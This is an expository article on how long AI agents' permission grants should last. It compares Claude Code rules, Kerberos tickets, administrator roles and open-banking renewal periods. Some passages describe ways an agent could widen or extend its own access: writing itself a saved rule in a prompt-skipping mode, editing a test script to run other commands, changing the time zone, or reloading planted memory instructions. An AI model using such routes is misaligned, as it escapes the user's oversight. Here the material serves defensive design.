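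Saved and unsaved grants work the same way until something restarts. Suppose the manager approves edits to the spreadsheet on Monday and closes her laptop that evening without quitting anything. The laptop sleeps with its memory intact, so the assistant can still edit the file on Tuesday with either kind of grant. On Tuesday night, a system update reboots the machine. On Wednesday, the assistant can edit the file only if the grant was saved, even though the manager is still doing the same work.

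### What a restart clears in Claude Code

Claude Code saves each conversation to disk as the user works, so a conversation can outlast the process (the running copy of the program). According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, approvals "for this session" carry over when the user branches a conversation inside the same process, but not when she copies it into a new process. The list of what a resumed conversation restores doesn't include them either.

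| What happens | Conversation | Approvals for the session | Saved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user branches the conversation in the running program | Copied | Kept | Kept |
| The user copies the conversation into a new process | Copied | Lost | Kept |
| The user quits and later resumes the conversation | Restored | Lost | Kept |
| The machine reboots | Still on disk | Lost | Kept |

A user who quits and resumes a session sees the whole conversation, including the edits Claude made with her approval. Claude has the same history in its context and may assume it can keep editing. But the harness has lost the grant, so it prompts her for approval again.

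Permission modes follow different rules. A mode is a broad grant that determines which actions need a prompt. In "accept edits" mode, for example, Claude can create, change, move and delete files in the working directory without asking. Claude Code restores this mode if the user resumes a conversation by name from the terminal, but if she picks the same conversation from a list, it starts in the mode a new session would use.

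The most dangerous mode, which skips nearly all approval prompts, doesn't carry over when a user resumes a session. She has to turn it on again at launch or make it her default in a settings file. This reset is based on the mode's sensitivity, but it does little for people who choose the mode every time. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode in June 2026.

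### Why file edits expire before shell commands

In Claude Code, an approval to edit files ends with the session, but "don't ask again" for a shell command is permanent, as is an approval to fetch pages from a particular website.

Approval to edit files expires sooner than approval to run shell commands, which looks backwards because file edits are easier to undo. Anthropic explains that Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the old version, even after resuming a conversation. A shell command can do anything the user could do from the terminal, and no snapshot can undo a change to a remote database.

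The best reason to save command approvals but reset edit approvals is that an edit approval is less specific. A rule for `npm test *` names the command, and running a project's tests will probably do much the same thing next month. An approval to edit files doesn't specify what Claude will write, which depends on the task. Programmers also run the same tests in almost every session, so resetting that approval would make them answer the same question repeatedly.

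Edits can also change what a saved command does. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file defines as its test, so an agent that can edit that file can put another command there and run it under the saved rule. If edit approvals never ended, a rule allowing only `npm test` could permanently let the agent run almost any command.

This defence fails for broad rules. A saved rule for `python *` lets the agent run any Python code, and it lasts as long as the one for tests. Claude Code ignores such rules in auto mode because they would let commands skip the automated reviewer. But it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, even if she switches to manual approval because she wants closer control.

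It would be better to base a grant's lifetime on what the rule allows than on the type of tool. The test command could keep a saved grant, approval for file edits could last for a session, and publishing code could need approval each time. Users can already require approval for each publish by writing an "ask" rule for `git push *`, which sends code to a shared server. An "ask" rule takes priority over any rule that allows the same command.

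### How saved rules spread

A saved rule can apply more widely than the user had in mind when she approved it. An older edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a saved shell rule as permanent for one command in one project directory. In the current documentation, the rule covers the whole repository, including separate working copies that a developer may have set up to isolate risky experiments. Approving several commands joined in one line can save up to five rules at once.

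A project can also include settings files, so a developer who downloads someone else's code may receive rules that allow commands she has never seen. Claude Code doesn't apply these rules until she accepts a dialog that lists them. It immediately applies rules that forbid an action or require a prompt, since they can only restrict the agent. Once she accepts the dialog, Claude Code remembers that she trusts the repository. If she starts it in her home directory, which may contain all her files, it remembers her trust only for that session and asks again next time.

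An agent might even write a rule for itself. Claude Code normally asks before changing the folder that holds its settings, but the mode that skips prompts skips this one too. An agent misled during such a session could add a rule that stays in force after the user restarts in a safer mode.

A saved rule contains a tool and a pattern but no end date, so it stays in effect until somebody remembers to remove it. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it comes from. If the user deletes a rule while Claude is working, the change takes effect at the next tool call.

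Some tools lead people to save grants because they offer no shorter-lived way to avoid repeated prompts. In *Agent Session Scoped Permissions*, a user of the coding assistant Cursor describes trying to let an agent edit files outside its project folder without a prompt each time. The only way the user had found was to add the location to a settings file shared by all their Cursor agents. This would give every agent lasting access when only one needed it for an afternoon, so the user asked Cursor for approvals that end with the session.

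### One-time permissions on phones and in browsers

Phones have had a middle option for years. Android introduced "Only this time" in 2020 for location, the camera and the microphone. An app keeps access while it is on screen and for a short time after the user leaves it. If the app has started a task that shows a continuous notification, such as recording a run, access lasts until that task stops. On an iPhone, "Allow Once" lets an app use the phone's location until the user stops using the app.

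Chrome offers "Allow this time" for the same three kinds of access on websites. The permission ends when the user closes or leaves the site, and after 16 hours at the latest.

These rules depend on things the user can see, such as an open app or tab, whereas few people know when a process last restarted. Android's notification rule would suit an assistant that works in the background. The manager's email grant could last while a visible sign shows that the assistant is working, and end when she dismisses the sign. A maximum like Chrome's would end the grant if she forgot to do so.

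### How long "until restart" lasts

A restart reset is a safe default because a harness that has lost its record of approvals prompts the user for approval again. Nobody has to review old rules, and if the harness saves nothing, the user knows after a restart that the assistant holds no grants, without checking a list.

Restarts follow crashes, updates and flat batteries, which have little to do with how risky a grant is. A crash halfway through the manager's database correction would end the grant while the assistant still needed it. An update might clear a dozen harmless grants, and she would have to approve them all again just when she wants to get back to work. But a dangerous grant on a machine that rarely restarts could last for months.

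If a laptop reboots every 24 hours, a grant approved at a random moment lasts 12 hours on average. On a server that reboots every 90 days, the same grant lasts 45 days. Irregular restarts make this worse. If *X* is the time between restarts, the average life of the grant is

E[*X*²] / (2E[*X*])

Suppose half the gaps between restarts last one day and the other half last 60 days. If the same number of restarts were evenly spaced, they would be 30.5 days apart, and an approval given at a random moment would last about 15 days on average. With the uneven gaps, the average is 29.5 days, because a random moment is far more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Real approvals may last even longer, because many are given just after a restart, when the agent has to ask again, and those last for nearly the whole gap.

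A restart is therefore useful as an extra ending, but a poor replacement for a time limit.

A restart also may not return an agent to a known starting point, because agents keep more than grants between sessions. Claude Code loads notes from earlier sessions into each new one. If an attacker has planted an instruction in those notes, a restart removes the agent's unsaved permissions but reloads the instruction. The agent may then ask for the same permissions again.

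Recovering from a crash can also lead an agent to reuse authority it has already used up, a problem *Always-On Agents* describes in its review of earlier research. If the agent returns to a saved checkpoint and repeats a payment, its new request may differ slightly from the old one, in which case the payment service treats it as a second purchase. A harness can prevent this by recording used approvals and completed actions separately from the checkpoint. Claude Code takes the simpler precaution of not rerunning a tool call that a crash interrupted.

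### Agents that remember between tasks

When agents reset between tasks, a designer could check their safety one task at a time. *Always-On Agents* examines agents that keep their state instead. It calls an agent always-on if it carries state forward, regardless of how long it runs. An agent that runs once a day with the previous day's permissions is therefore always-on, while one that runs continuously but wipes its state after each request is not.

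The survey sorted its 435 works by six properties of stored state, such as where a piece of information came from and whether someone can revise it. Authority, meaning what allows stored information to affect an action, was the rarest of the six. It came up in 72 works, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

These counts describe the survey's sample, not the whole field, and two people sorting the same works agreed only moderately on the properties. But most of the search rounds targeted work on authority, deletion and recovery, so the choice of searches is unlikely to explain the shortage.

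One of the few surveyed works that let authority lapse extends a reset to an agent's helpers. The parent agent sends a regular signal, and a helper's authority expires within a fixed time if the signal stops. Without something like this, a helper that the manager's assistant had started on another machine could keep sending email after she quit the assistant.

### New models and new tools

An agent is often unchanged after a restart, and an update can change it without one. If the manager approved email access for an assistant running one model, it isn't obvious that the approval should cover the next model. In malware tests, Wang, Qian and colleagues found that two models can behave very differently with the same access. Claude Code's saved rules specify a command but not a model, so they still apply after the model changes.

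*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a rule for when a grant should survive such changes. Each grant has a fixed ceiling, the full set of effects the user has agreed to. The grant also lists the kinds of change it may survive. If any other kind of change occurs, the system suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is within the ceiling.

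Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only if the agent meets conditions set in the grant. At time *t*, the system takes the authority proposed for the agent and removes anything outside the ceiling:

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*

Suppose the manager's ceiling includes reading her calendar and emailing her staff. The assistant might start with the calendar alone and get access to email after a week without mistakes. It could not earn access to the database through good work, because that would require a new grant from her. Zhang and Zhang insist on this because an agent can influence the evidence of its own success, and may even write the tests that it passes.

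They identify six kinds of change that can make an old grant out of date.

| What changes | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model, instructions or memory | A new model version | Assess the agent again and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Its tools or credentials | A tool that can post to a website | Work out again what the agent can do, then narrow the grant or ask |
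| Its helpers | A new agent that takes over part of the job | Give the helper less authority, for its part only |
| The stage of the task | Moving from drafting an email to sending it | Switch to the authority approved for that stage |
| The content it relies on | Text from a web page that becomes a stored instruction | Track the source and review it before high-impact actions |
| The safeguards around it | A weaker sandbox or a changed approval rule | Stop until someone with higher authority approves the change |

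Suspending every grant after any change would be impractical. An agent that saves notes about its user's preferences changes its memory all the time, so the user would face constant approval prompts. Checking only the list of tools misses too much, because an agent can move from testing code to publishing it with the same tools, and a tool can keep its name while the remote service behind it changes.

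Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling under their scheme, provided that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and correctly identifies what the action could do. They haven't yet measured how often real grants go out of date, or how many harmless changes would trigger a suspension. The proof also depends on the manager setting a sensible ceiling, because one that is too high protects little and one that is too low interrupts useful work.

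For her own grants, a new model is a good reason to renew approval for database writes, because one mistake can affect many customers, but a weak reason to interrupt access to her free and busy times. If the assistant can read her full calendar entries, a new tool that can post to a public website would let it publish details of the redundancy meeting, so the harness should suspend calendar access until she has reviewed that access and the tool together.

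## Day boundaries and working hours

A day boundary is a fixed clock time at which all of a day's grants expire, whereas a duration of about a day starts with each approval. If the manager approves calendar access at 9:00, email at 11:30 and a shared folder at 16:30, three eight-hour grants end at 17:00, 19:30 and 00:30. With an 18:00 boundary, all three end then, and she knows without checking a list that the assistant holds none of those grants that evening.

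How long such a grant lasts depends on when she approves it. If her approvals are spread evenly between 9:00 and 17:30, grants that end at 18:00 last between 30 minutes and nine hours, or 4.75 hours on average. Grants that end at midnight last 10.75 hours on average, and most of that time is after she has gone home.

### Login tickets at MIT

MIT built Kerberos, an early system that gave people access for about a working day, in the 1980s for its campus computer network, Project Athena. Steiner, Neuman and Schiller (1988), in *Kerberos*, explain that Athena's users had complete control of their workstations, so a mail or file server couldn't rely on a workstation to identify its user correctly. Users typed a password once, at login, and received a ticket-granting ticket that worked for eight hours. Their software used it to obtain a separate ticket for each service without asking for the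 password again.

Each service ticket lasted for the shorter of the service's default lifetime and the time left on the ticket-granting ticket. Someone who first opened her mail five hours after logging in got a mail ticket for three hours at most. All access from one login therefore expired within eight hours, so each user's cutoff depended on when she logged in.

Steiner and colleagues listed the right ticket lifetime among their open problems. A long lifetime gave a thief more time to use a stolen ticket, for example if someone forgot to log out of a public workstation, but a short one meant people had to type their passwords more often.

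MIT's 1988 dialogue *Designing an Authentication System* gives the reasoning behind the number. One character suggests that tickets should last as long as a typical workstation session, "say eight hours". The other soon points out that if she copies his tickets and he logs out after two hours, he destroys his own copies, but hers still work for about six more hours.

The characters consider single-use tickets but reject them as clumsy. Instead, they require a fresh proof with each use of a ticket. The proof is valid for a couple of minutes, and only someone with a matching secret key can produce it. The ticket can still last all day because a copy alone is no longer enough to use it.

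The day's access also didn't cover password changes. A user had to type the old password again, even in the first hour of a session, so that a passer-by at an unattended workstation couldn't change it. A day grant for an assistant should have similar exceptions, and access to the manager's production database is an obvious one.

### Renewable tickets and current defaults

Version 4 of Kerberos stored a ticket's lifetime as a number from 0 to 255, in units of five minutes, so the longest ticket lasted 1,275 minutes, or 21¼ hours. This was too short for some sites, such as those running long simulations that needed valid tickets throughout (Kohl, Neuman and Ts'o, *The Evolution of the Kerberos Authentication Service*).

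Kerberos version 5 introduced renewable tickets, which have two end times. A ticket stops working at the first end time unless the user's software exchanges it for a new one with the Kerberos server before then. The server won't renew it past the second end time. If someone reports a ticket stolen, the server can refuse the next renewal, so a thief loses access when the current period ends. With ten-hour periods, that could be almost ten hours after the report.

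| System | Life of a login ticket | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Athena in 1988 | 8 hours | None |
| Windows | 10 hours by default | Microsoft advises a limit of 7 days |
| MIT's own version | 1 day by default | Off by default |

The Windows figures come from Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket* and *Maximum lifetime for user ticket renewal*. For MIT's version, Ubuntu's manual gives the ticket lifetime that a user's software requests, and MIT's *kdc.conf* gives a server maximum of 24 hours. Distributors sometimes change these settings. Ben (2016) mentions on a Kerberos mailing list that Debian's package set the maximum to ten hours on first installation.

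Microsoft suggests that Windows tickets last four to ten hours. With a longer ticket, people might reach the network outside their permitted sign-in hours or after the company has disabled their accounts. Microsoft objects to very short tickets because they add load to the server, whereas Steiner and colleagues worried about people retyping passwords. Software can easily renew a ticket in the background, but renewal doesn't show that anyone still wants the access. An assistant's harness could safely renew a technical credential every hour, as long as a person had set the final end time.

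Background renewal also needs to run often enough that a failed attempt can be retried before access expires. Delinea's documentation page for its commercial login product, *krb5.cache.renew.interval*, gives a renewal interval of four hours, which allows two attempts during a ten-hour ticket.

One long job can create a reason to raise the limit for everyone. In the mailing-list thread *Kerberos ticket maximum renewable lifetime*, someone whose computing jobs could run for more than a week found that no setting above 24 hours had any effect. A reply warned that changing the ticket lifetime would affect every ticket. An exception for the one job would be safer, if the software allowed it.

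### Timed administrator roles

Cloud services apply similar limits to powerful roles. In Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, a company can make an employee eligible for an administrator role without making the role active. The employee activates it when she needs it, and it lapses after a set time. According to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, the company can set the maximum for each role at 1 to 24 hours. The same range applies to roles in Microsoft's directory service. The company can also require a written reason or another person's approval.

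The time limit runs from activation, so under the 24-hour maximum a role activated at 16:30 can stay active all night. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that many companies set the maximum above four hours, although most of these roles are needed only for short tasks. Users can choose a shorter time but often leave the setting unchanged.

Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, recommends two hours of access for a job that should take an hour and a half. If the employee keeps a company default of eight hours, the same job leaves six and a half hours of unneeded access instead of half an hour. The exercise also advises anyone who can't begin until after 15:00 to schedule the access to start later. Since people tend to accept defaults, a harness should default to a short period for sensitive access and require users to select a longer one themselves.

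### Three rules for the end of the day

One harness ends each grant eight hours after approval, another at the next 18:00, and a third at the next midnight. Under the second and third rules, the length of a grant depends on the time of day it was approved.

| Approval | Eight hours from approval | Next 18:00 | Next midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 17:00 (8 hours) | 18:00 (9 hours) | 0:00 (15 hours) |
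| 16:30 | 0:30 (8 hours) | 18:00 (1.5 hours) | 0:00 (7.5 hours) |
| 23:30 | 7:30 (8 hours) | 18:00 the next day (18.5 hours) | 0:00 (0.5 hours) |

The manager works from 9:00 to 17:30. Under the eight-hour rule, her 9:00 grant expires half an hour before she leaves, while her 16:30 grant lasts until seven hours after she leaves. The 18:00 boundary suits both grants, unless she works late.

The eight-hour rule, however, exactly fits the shift of a colleague who works from 23:30 to 7:30. The 18:00 boundary leaves her grants open for ten and a half hours after her shift, including while she sleeps, and the midnight boundary ends them 30 minutes into her shift.

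A midnight cutoff is easy to explain, but it suits only people who stop work around then. Its only advantage for the manager is that she can work late without a new prompt.

A day boundary works better when combined with an absolute limit. With a ten-hour limit and an 18:00 boundary, the manager's grants still end at 18:00, and the night worker's end at 9:30, two hours after her shift. The limit also stops grants from lasting all weekend if the boundary applies only on weekdays. Without it, a grant approved at 18:30 on Friday would last 71.5 hours, until 18:00 on Monday.

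### Renewals that fit the working day

A day boundary moves the renewal prompts to the next morning, when the manager can deal with them together. Suppose she has six low-risk grants, each takes 20 seconds to read, and getting back to her work after an interruption takes a minute. Six prompts scattered through the day take eight minutes, while one review before she starts work takes two. These times are invented, but the saving should come from avoiding interruptions, not from skipping the reading, as would happen if she got through all six in ten seconds.

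Privileged Identity Management groups requests in a similar way. If a company requires a fresh login for each activation, one login covers any other roles the same person activates within ten minutes. The person still has to activate each role separately, which is a better model for the morning review than a single "renew all" button.

The drawback of a morning review is that the manager decides before she knows what access the assistant will need that day. If she renews email access at 9:00 and the assistant sends nothing, the access stays open for nine hours unused. The review should therefore list only low-risk grants that the assistant used on the last working day. It is poorly suited to database access, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

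Grants can also follow the pattern of work within a day. The manager's emails come in a burst before lunch, so her email grant could end at 13:00, while her calendar grant could last until 18:00. If a low-risk grant runs out while she is writing a report, and the assistant has other work to do, the harness can hold the renewal prompt until she next messages the assistant, when her attention is already on it. The harness can't hold the prompt for long if the assistant is stuck without the grant.

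A fixed boundary works less well at deadlines. On the last evening of a financial quarter, an 18:00 boundary would interrupt her when she is most hurried and least likely to read anything. That morning, she could move the boundary for her low-risk grants to 21:00 for one day only.

### Shifts and time zones

In a customer-service team with shifts from 6:00 to 14:00 and from 14:00 to 22:00, an 18:00 boundary falls in the middle of the second shift. A boundary at each handover is better, because the departing supervisor can no longer watch what an assistant does with her approvals, and the arriving one may know of a reason to refuse some of them. The harness could show the new supervisor the unfinished jobs and the access each one needs, a few minutes before the old grants expire.

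Travel can also change how long a grant lasts if the harness follows the clock on the manager's laptop. If she flies from London to New York, a nine-hour grant that she approved at 9:00 in London ends at 18:00 in New York. That is 23:00 in London, so the grant lasts fourteen hours. On a flight the other way, a nine-hour grant lasts only four hours. An agent that can change the computer's settings could even extend its own grant by changing the time zone.

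The harness can avoid this by calculating the exact expiry time when she approves the grant and ignoring later changes to the laptop's clock. If she wants the boundary to switch to New York time, she can approve the change there. The boundary should also not fall in the early hours, because 1:30 a.m. occurs twice on the night British clocks go back.

### Expiry in the middle of a write

If the assistant starts a four-minute correction to the delivery dates at 17:58, a strict boundary at 18:00 stops it halfway, which does the same damage as revoking the grant mid-task.

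Windows avoids such interruptions by checking a ticket only when a program opens a connection. According to Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for service ticket*, work on an open connection continues after the ticket expires. Under this rule, the correction would finish at 18:02. But an assistant that kept its connection open could also start new corrections at midnight, just as a privileged shell stays privileged after `sudo`'s timer expires.

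A better rule for an agent is to check the grant before every write and give a write already in progress a few minutes at most to finish. The harness could also refuse to start a four-minute job after 17:55. The assistant can make the correction as a single database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If something stops it, every order keeps its old date until morning. Emails can't be sent as an all-or-nothing transaction, so the harness should stop between messages and record which ones have gone out.

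### Overnight jobs

Some companies may want agents to work only when people are around. SC Media gives an example from Saviynt, which sells software that checks agents' requests. The software could let an agent update customers' contact details only during business hours, when employees use the same systems and may notice a mistake. Unlike a day boundary, this rule restores access every morning without a new approval. The agent has standing access during business hours, which on the manager's schedule would be 42.5 of the 168 hours in a week.

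Other jobs have to run at night. Suppose a delivery company sends the retailer revised dates at 2:00 and customers start checking their orders at 6:00. The assistant needs about four minutes to copy the dates into the production database. The manager could leave the assistant's database access open all night, let it wake her to approve the job, or approve the job before she goes home.

If access stays open from 18:00 to 8:00, nearly fourteen of those hours are unneeded. The earlier formula for grant length used an invented price of $100 for each unneeded hour of database access, which comes to about $1,393 a night.

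An advance approval can be much narrower. It might run from 2:00 to 2:20 and allow changes only to the delivery dates of orders in the delivery company's file. The unneeded time then falls to 16 minutes. If the narrower scope lowers the expected harm to $1 per unneeded hour, as in the earlier example, the total is about 27 cents. Kerberos has had something similar since version 5. Kohl and colleagues describe postdated tickets for batch jobs, which don't work until their start time has passed and the Kerberos server has validated them. An assistant's harness could use that validation step to confirm that the manager hasn't cancelled the job since she approved it.

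The case for waking her is that she could look at the actual file. At 17:00 she can only approve a job whose contents nobody has seen yet, and the file might be empty or give every order the wrong year. Say that a bad file would cost $20,000, that she would catch half of the bad files at 2:00, and that waking her costs $50 in lost sleep and a worse day's work. Waking her every night is then worthwhile only if more than one file in 200 is bad:

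50 / (0.5 × 20,000) = 0.005

She may catch fewer than half on a phone in the dark, which would make the case for waking her weaker still.

Software can do some of the checking while she sleeps. Her approval could allow at most 500 changes, none with a date in the past or more than 60 days ahead, and the harness, not the model, would enforce those limits. If the file fails these checks, the assistant leaves the old dates in place, and the harness wakes her only if waiting until morning would do serious harm. If it had to wake her one night in fifty, the average cost would be $1 a night. Where a delay does no harm, the assistant can prepare the changes overnight without database access and let her approve them at 9:00.

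Access for a nightly job works well with two end times, like those of a renewable ticket. Each night's access lasts 20 minutes, and the whole series ends after a week unless the manager renews it at her Monday review. The assistant then has access for 140 minutes a week instead of all 10,080. If the manager is on holiday that Monday and nobody else can renew the series, customers will see old dates on Tuesday morning, so she should name a deputy before she leaves.

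## Consents renewed every few months

Some access has to last longer than a working day. Suppose the manager asks her assistant to watch her inbox all year and alert her when a supplier warns of a delay. She would have to approve the same job about 250 times a year if the grant ended every evening, but if it never ended, the assistant might still be reading her mail long after she stopped dealing with suppliers.

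Periodic renewal is a compromise. The grant has an absolute limit of some months and continues past it only if the user acts. She may have to reauthenticate, which means proving again who she is, or reconfirm, which means agreeing again that she wants the access. Reauthentication protects her against someone else using her account, but she could pass any identity check and still renew access for an assistant she no longer wants. Reconfirmation protects her against grants she has forgotten, but an intruder at her unlocked laptop could easily click "keep this access".

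The best evidence on renewal comes from open banking, where a customer lets an outside company read her bank accounts. The company might run a budgeting app that shows her balances at several banks, or accounting software that collects a firm's transactions overnight.

### The European 90-day rule

EU law requires strong customer authentication whenever someone views a payment account online, even through an outside company. The customer must provide at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from her phone. Applied literally, the rule would have made her log in every time the company updated its data overnight.

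The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed standards, therefore created an exemption. Its *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) explains that a bank could skip the check if the company saw only balances and recent transactions and the customer had authenticated within the past 90 days. The standards took effect in September 2019.

Banks didn't have to use the exemption. Some asked customers to authenticate every 90 days, some more often, and others at every access. Each bank counted the days separately, so even with the full 90 days, a customer with accounts at four banks had to authenticate about 16 times a year, often on different dates, to keep one budgeting app working.

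The EBA proposed to double the interval to 180 days, which would halve the number of renewals, and to make the exemption compulsory for access through outside companies. It received 1,278 responses. Some respondents favoured keeping 90 days because a longer interval could increase the risk of fraud. Others wanted a year or more, and a few wanted no renewal at all. The EBA replied that it couldn't abolish renewal without a change in the law. It defended 180 days as a good balance between security and competition, but didn't derive the number from fraud data.

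It justified a longer interval by pointing to other safeguards. A bank can demand authentication at any time if it has evidence of fraud, and the outside companies are supervised and must identify themselves with a certificate at each access. The European Commission adopted the proposal in a regulation. An assistant's harness could likewise combine a long renewal interval with an immediate check if something suspicious happens, such as an attempt to download the whole mailbox.

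### Customers lost at renewal

The UK kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU, but its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), soon proposed to change them. The FCA's *Changes to the SCA-RTS* (2021) cites a well-established provider whose customer churn rose from 6.9% to 44% after 90-day reauthentication began. Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement* reports a trade association's estimate that companies were losing 20–40% of customers at the 90-day mark.

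The FCA concluded that people often failed to renew because of the login process, not because they had lost interest. Most customers of the provider with 44% churn said they were satisfied. Customers logged in on the bank's own pages, so the outside company could do little to make the process easier.

Churn figures alone can't show that customers still wanted the access they lost. Before the rule, a customer who lost interest in a budgeting app could stop opening it, and the company might keep reading her accounts and counting her as a customer. The first renewal would reveal many such cases at once. Part of the jump from 6.9% to 44% may therefore be forgotten access ending, which is the purpose of renewal. Satisfaction surveys don't rule this out, since people who have forgotten a service are unlikely to answer questions about it.

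The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication* reports that 32.7% of one provider's users didn't reauthenticate, though more than half of those who didn't logged in to the service afterwards. Of the remaining users, 40% renewed at day 90 and the others reconnected later.

| What the customer did | Customers | Was the access still wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed at day 90 | 269 | Yes |
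| Let it lapse, then reconnected | 404 | Yes |
| Never renewed, but logged in later | At least 164 | Probably |
| Never renewed or logged in again | At most 163 | Probably not |

Of the 731 customers who missed the deadline, at least 568, or 78%, came back in some way. So at this provider the rule mostly interrupted access that people wanted, though it also ended some that they probably didn't want. The article argues against the rule, and its figures come from one company. Some customers may have logged in only to close their accounts, and others may never have logged in because the service they relied on worked in the background.

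One provider told the FCA that disconnection put three quarters of its small-business customers at risk of cash-flow problems. A customer who didn't realise that her access had lapsed might see an old balance and spend money she no longer had.

The manager's inbox watcher could fail in the same way. Once its access lapses, it sends no alerts, and she may assume that no supplier is late. The harness should therefore notify her that the assistant has stopped reading her mail.

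### The UK switch to reconfirming consent

Under the FCA's final rules, published in November 2021 as *PS21/19*, a customer authenticates with her bank when she first connects an outside company. After that, the company must ask her at least every 90 days whether it may keep collecting her data. If she doesn't answer, it must stop until she does. According to PwC's *FCA clarifies safeguarding and SCA requirements for payment and e-money firms*, one answer can cover several accounts if the company identifies each of them. The customer with four banks could now answer about four questions a year instead of authenticating 16 times.

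The FCA kept a 90-day deadline to protect inactive customers, whose data would otherwise still be shared. It was less worried about unauthorised access, which it considered unlikely. Of 90 responses to the proposal, three opposed ending reauthentication and two thought the change didn't go far enough, according to the FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021). The regulator had no data from which to predict how many customers the new rule would save. Open banking in the UK now has over 16 million active users, by the FCA's count, but this doesn't show that the change worked, because the number of users had already doubled in the first nine months of 2020, under the old rule.

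The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, accepted that reauthenticating every 90 days was too cumbersome for many people. But it thought some friction was desirable, so it wanted to keep the requirement and extend the interval to six months or a year. It also wanted banks to remind customers every 90 days which data they were sharing and how to stop. Access continues if a customer ignores a reminder, so reminders can't interrupt a service she wants. But they also don't help anyone who never reads them, which is why the panel wanted a deadline as well.

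Another weakness of the UK design is that the company asking the customer to renew her consent usually benefits if she agrees, and it doesn't have to tell the bank her answer. The bank therefore can't tell a renewed consent from one the company never checked. A faulty harness could likewise keep reading the manager's mail after she refused, unless her mail provider also enforced an end date.

It would also help if someone other than the company kept a list of connections. The agreed texts of the EU's next payment rules appeared in April 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). They require dashboards where customers can monitor, withdraw or restore access, as Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes. For the manager, the equivalent would be a page at her mail provider that lists every assistant able to read her inbox.

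### Periods that users choose

Google lets people choose how long an outside app can copy their data, such as their YouTube history. Google's *Configure OAuth for your application* lists three choices: one export, 30 days of access, or 180 days. With either timed option, the app can export data every 24 hours until the period ends or the user revokes access. Users can renew from 90 days before expiry, according to Google's developer guide *Pengantar*, so a 180-day grant can be renewed from its halfway point and a 30-day grant from its first day. This gives people plenty of time to respond, whereas many bank customers missed the deadline.

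Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues didn't have this choice, as they could pick only "always share" or "ask me next time". But limiting how long access lasts doesn't limit how old the data can be. A single export can contain years of activity unless the app requests a shorter range. An assistant with access to an inbox for one day could read ten years of email, so the manager needs a separate limit on how far back it may look. The European exemption had such a limit, covering only the last 90 days of transactions.

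Failed renewals also affect how long a grant should last. The earlier formula for grant length weighed the burden of each prompt, *c*, against the harm from unneeded access. Suppose a user who still wants the access fails to renew it with probability *m*, and each failure costs her *L* before she restores the service. The burden of each prompt then becomes

*c* + *mL*

Suppose the manager wants calendar access to last two years on average, at the earlier invented prices of 50 cents per prompt and one cent per unneeded hour. If she never misses a renewal, the best interval is about 54 days. If she misses 30% of renewals and each miss costs $50, the best interval is about 287 days. Reducing the misses to 5% shortens it to about 131 days. Making renewal easier can therefore improve security, because it makes shorter intervals worthwhile.

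### Permissions that end through disuse

Android phones remove permissions from unused apps without asking the user first. The Android Developers Blog (2021) explains that people with dozens of apps struggle to keep track of what they have allowed, especially for apps they haven't opened in a long time. Android 11 introduced the automatic reset, and Google began extending it to billions more devices in December 2021.

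Google officially gives the period as "a few months". When The Register (2021) asked whether the company had left this vague to stop developers from gaming it, a spokesperson confirmed that it had. But the setting is visible on a phone connected to a computer, and billauer.co.il's *Android 12* reports it as 7,776,000,000 milliseconds, or exactly 90 days.

The time limit runs from the user's last interaction with the app, according to Android Developers' *App hibernation*. An app can't keep its permissions just by running in the background. This rule would be a problem for a child-safety app that a parent installs and rarely opens, so users can exempt individual apps.

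Ending access after a period of disuse can protect people as well as requiring renewal on a fixed schedule, with fewer prompts. Suppose someone loses interest in a service at a random moment. If consent must be renewed every 180 days, the unwanted access lasts another 90 days on average, and up to 180. If access ends after 90 days of disuse, it lasts 90 days from their last use. The average is the same, but a regular user never has to renew.

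Expiry based on disuse works badly for services that people want but rarely look at. An assistant that collects receipts for an annual tax return might lose access three months after the user last checked on it, and she might not find out until the return was due. With renewal on a fixed schedule, she would at least get a request to renew. Android's rule also applies to whole apps, so an app that someone opens every day can keep a permission it no longer needs.

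### An assistant that never looks unused

*Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that Google cancels an application's refresh token after six months without use. An assistant that checked an inbox every hour would keep its token valid indefinitely. Android's test works better because it is based on what the user does, but it is still too broad for an assistant, since the manager may talk to it daily about other things. The harness needs to track whether she still benefits from each grant.

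Suppose that on 5 January 2026 she lets the assistant read the shop's complaints inbox and email her a summary every Monday. She stops reading the summaries after 9 March because a new dashboard gives her the same information, but she forgets to cancel them. The assistant keeps reading the complaints every hour and sending summaries she doesn't open. She still uses the assistant every day to find free times in her calendar.

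| Rule for ending the inbox grant | When it ends | Days after she last read a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days without a check of the inbox | Never | No end |
| 90 days without the manager using the assistant | Never | No end |
| Renewal every 90 days | 5 April, if she doesn't renew | 27 |
| Renewal every 180 days | 4 July, if she doesn't renew | 117 |
| 90 days without her opening a summary | 7 June | 90 |
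| Four unopened summaries, when the next is due | 13 April | 35 |

The 90-day renewal does best here only because the deadline happens to come soon after she loses interest. If she had read her last summary on 6 April, the day after renewing, the access would have lasted another 89 days. She might also approve a renewal without thinking, which would extend the grant to 4 July. The rule based on unopened summaries doesn't need a careful answer from her. It also suits the job's weekly schedule, and a three-week holiday wouldn't trigger it.

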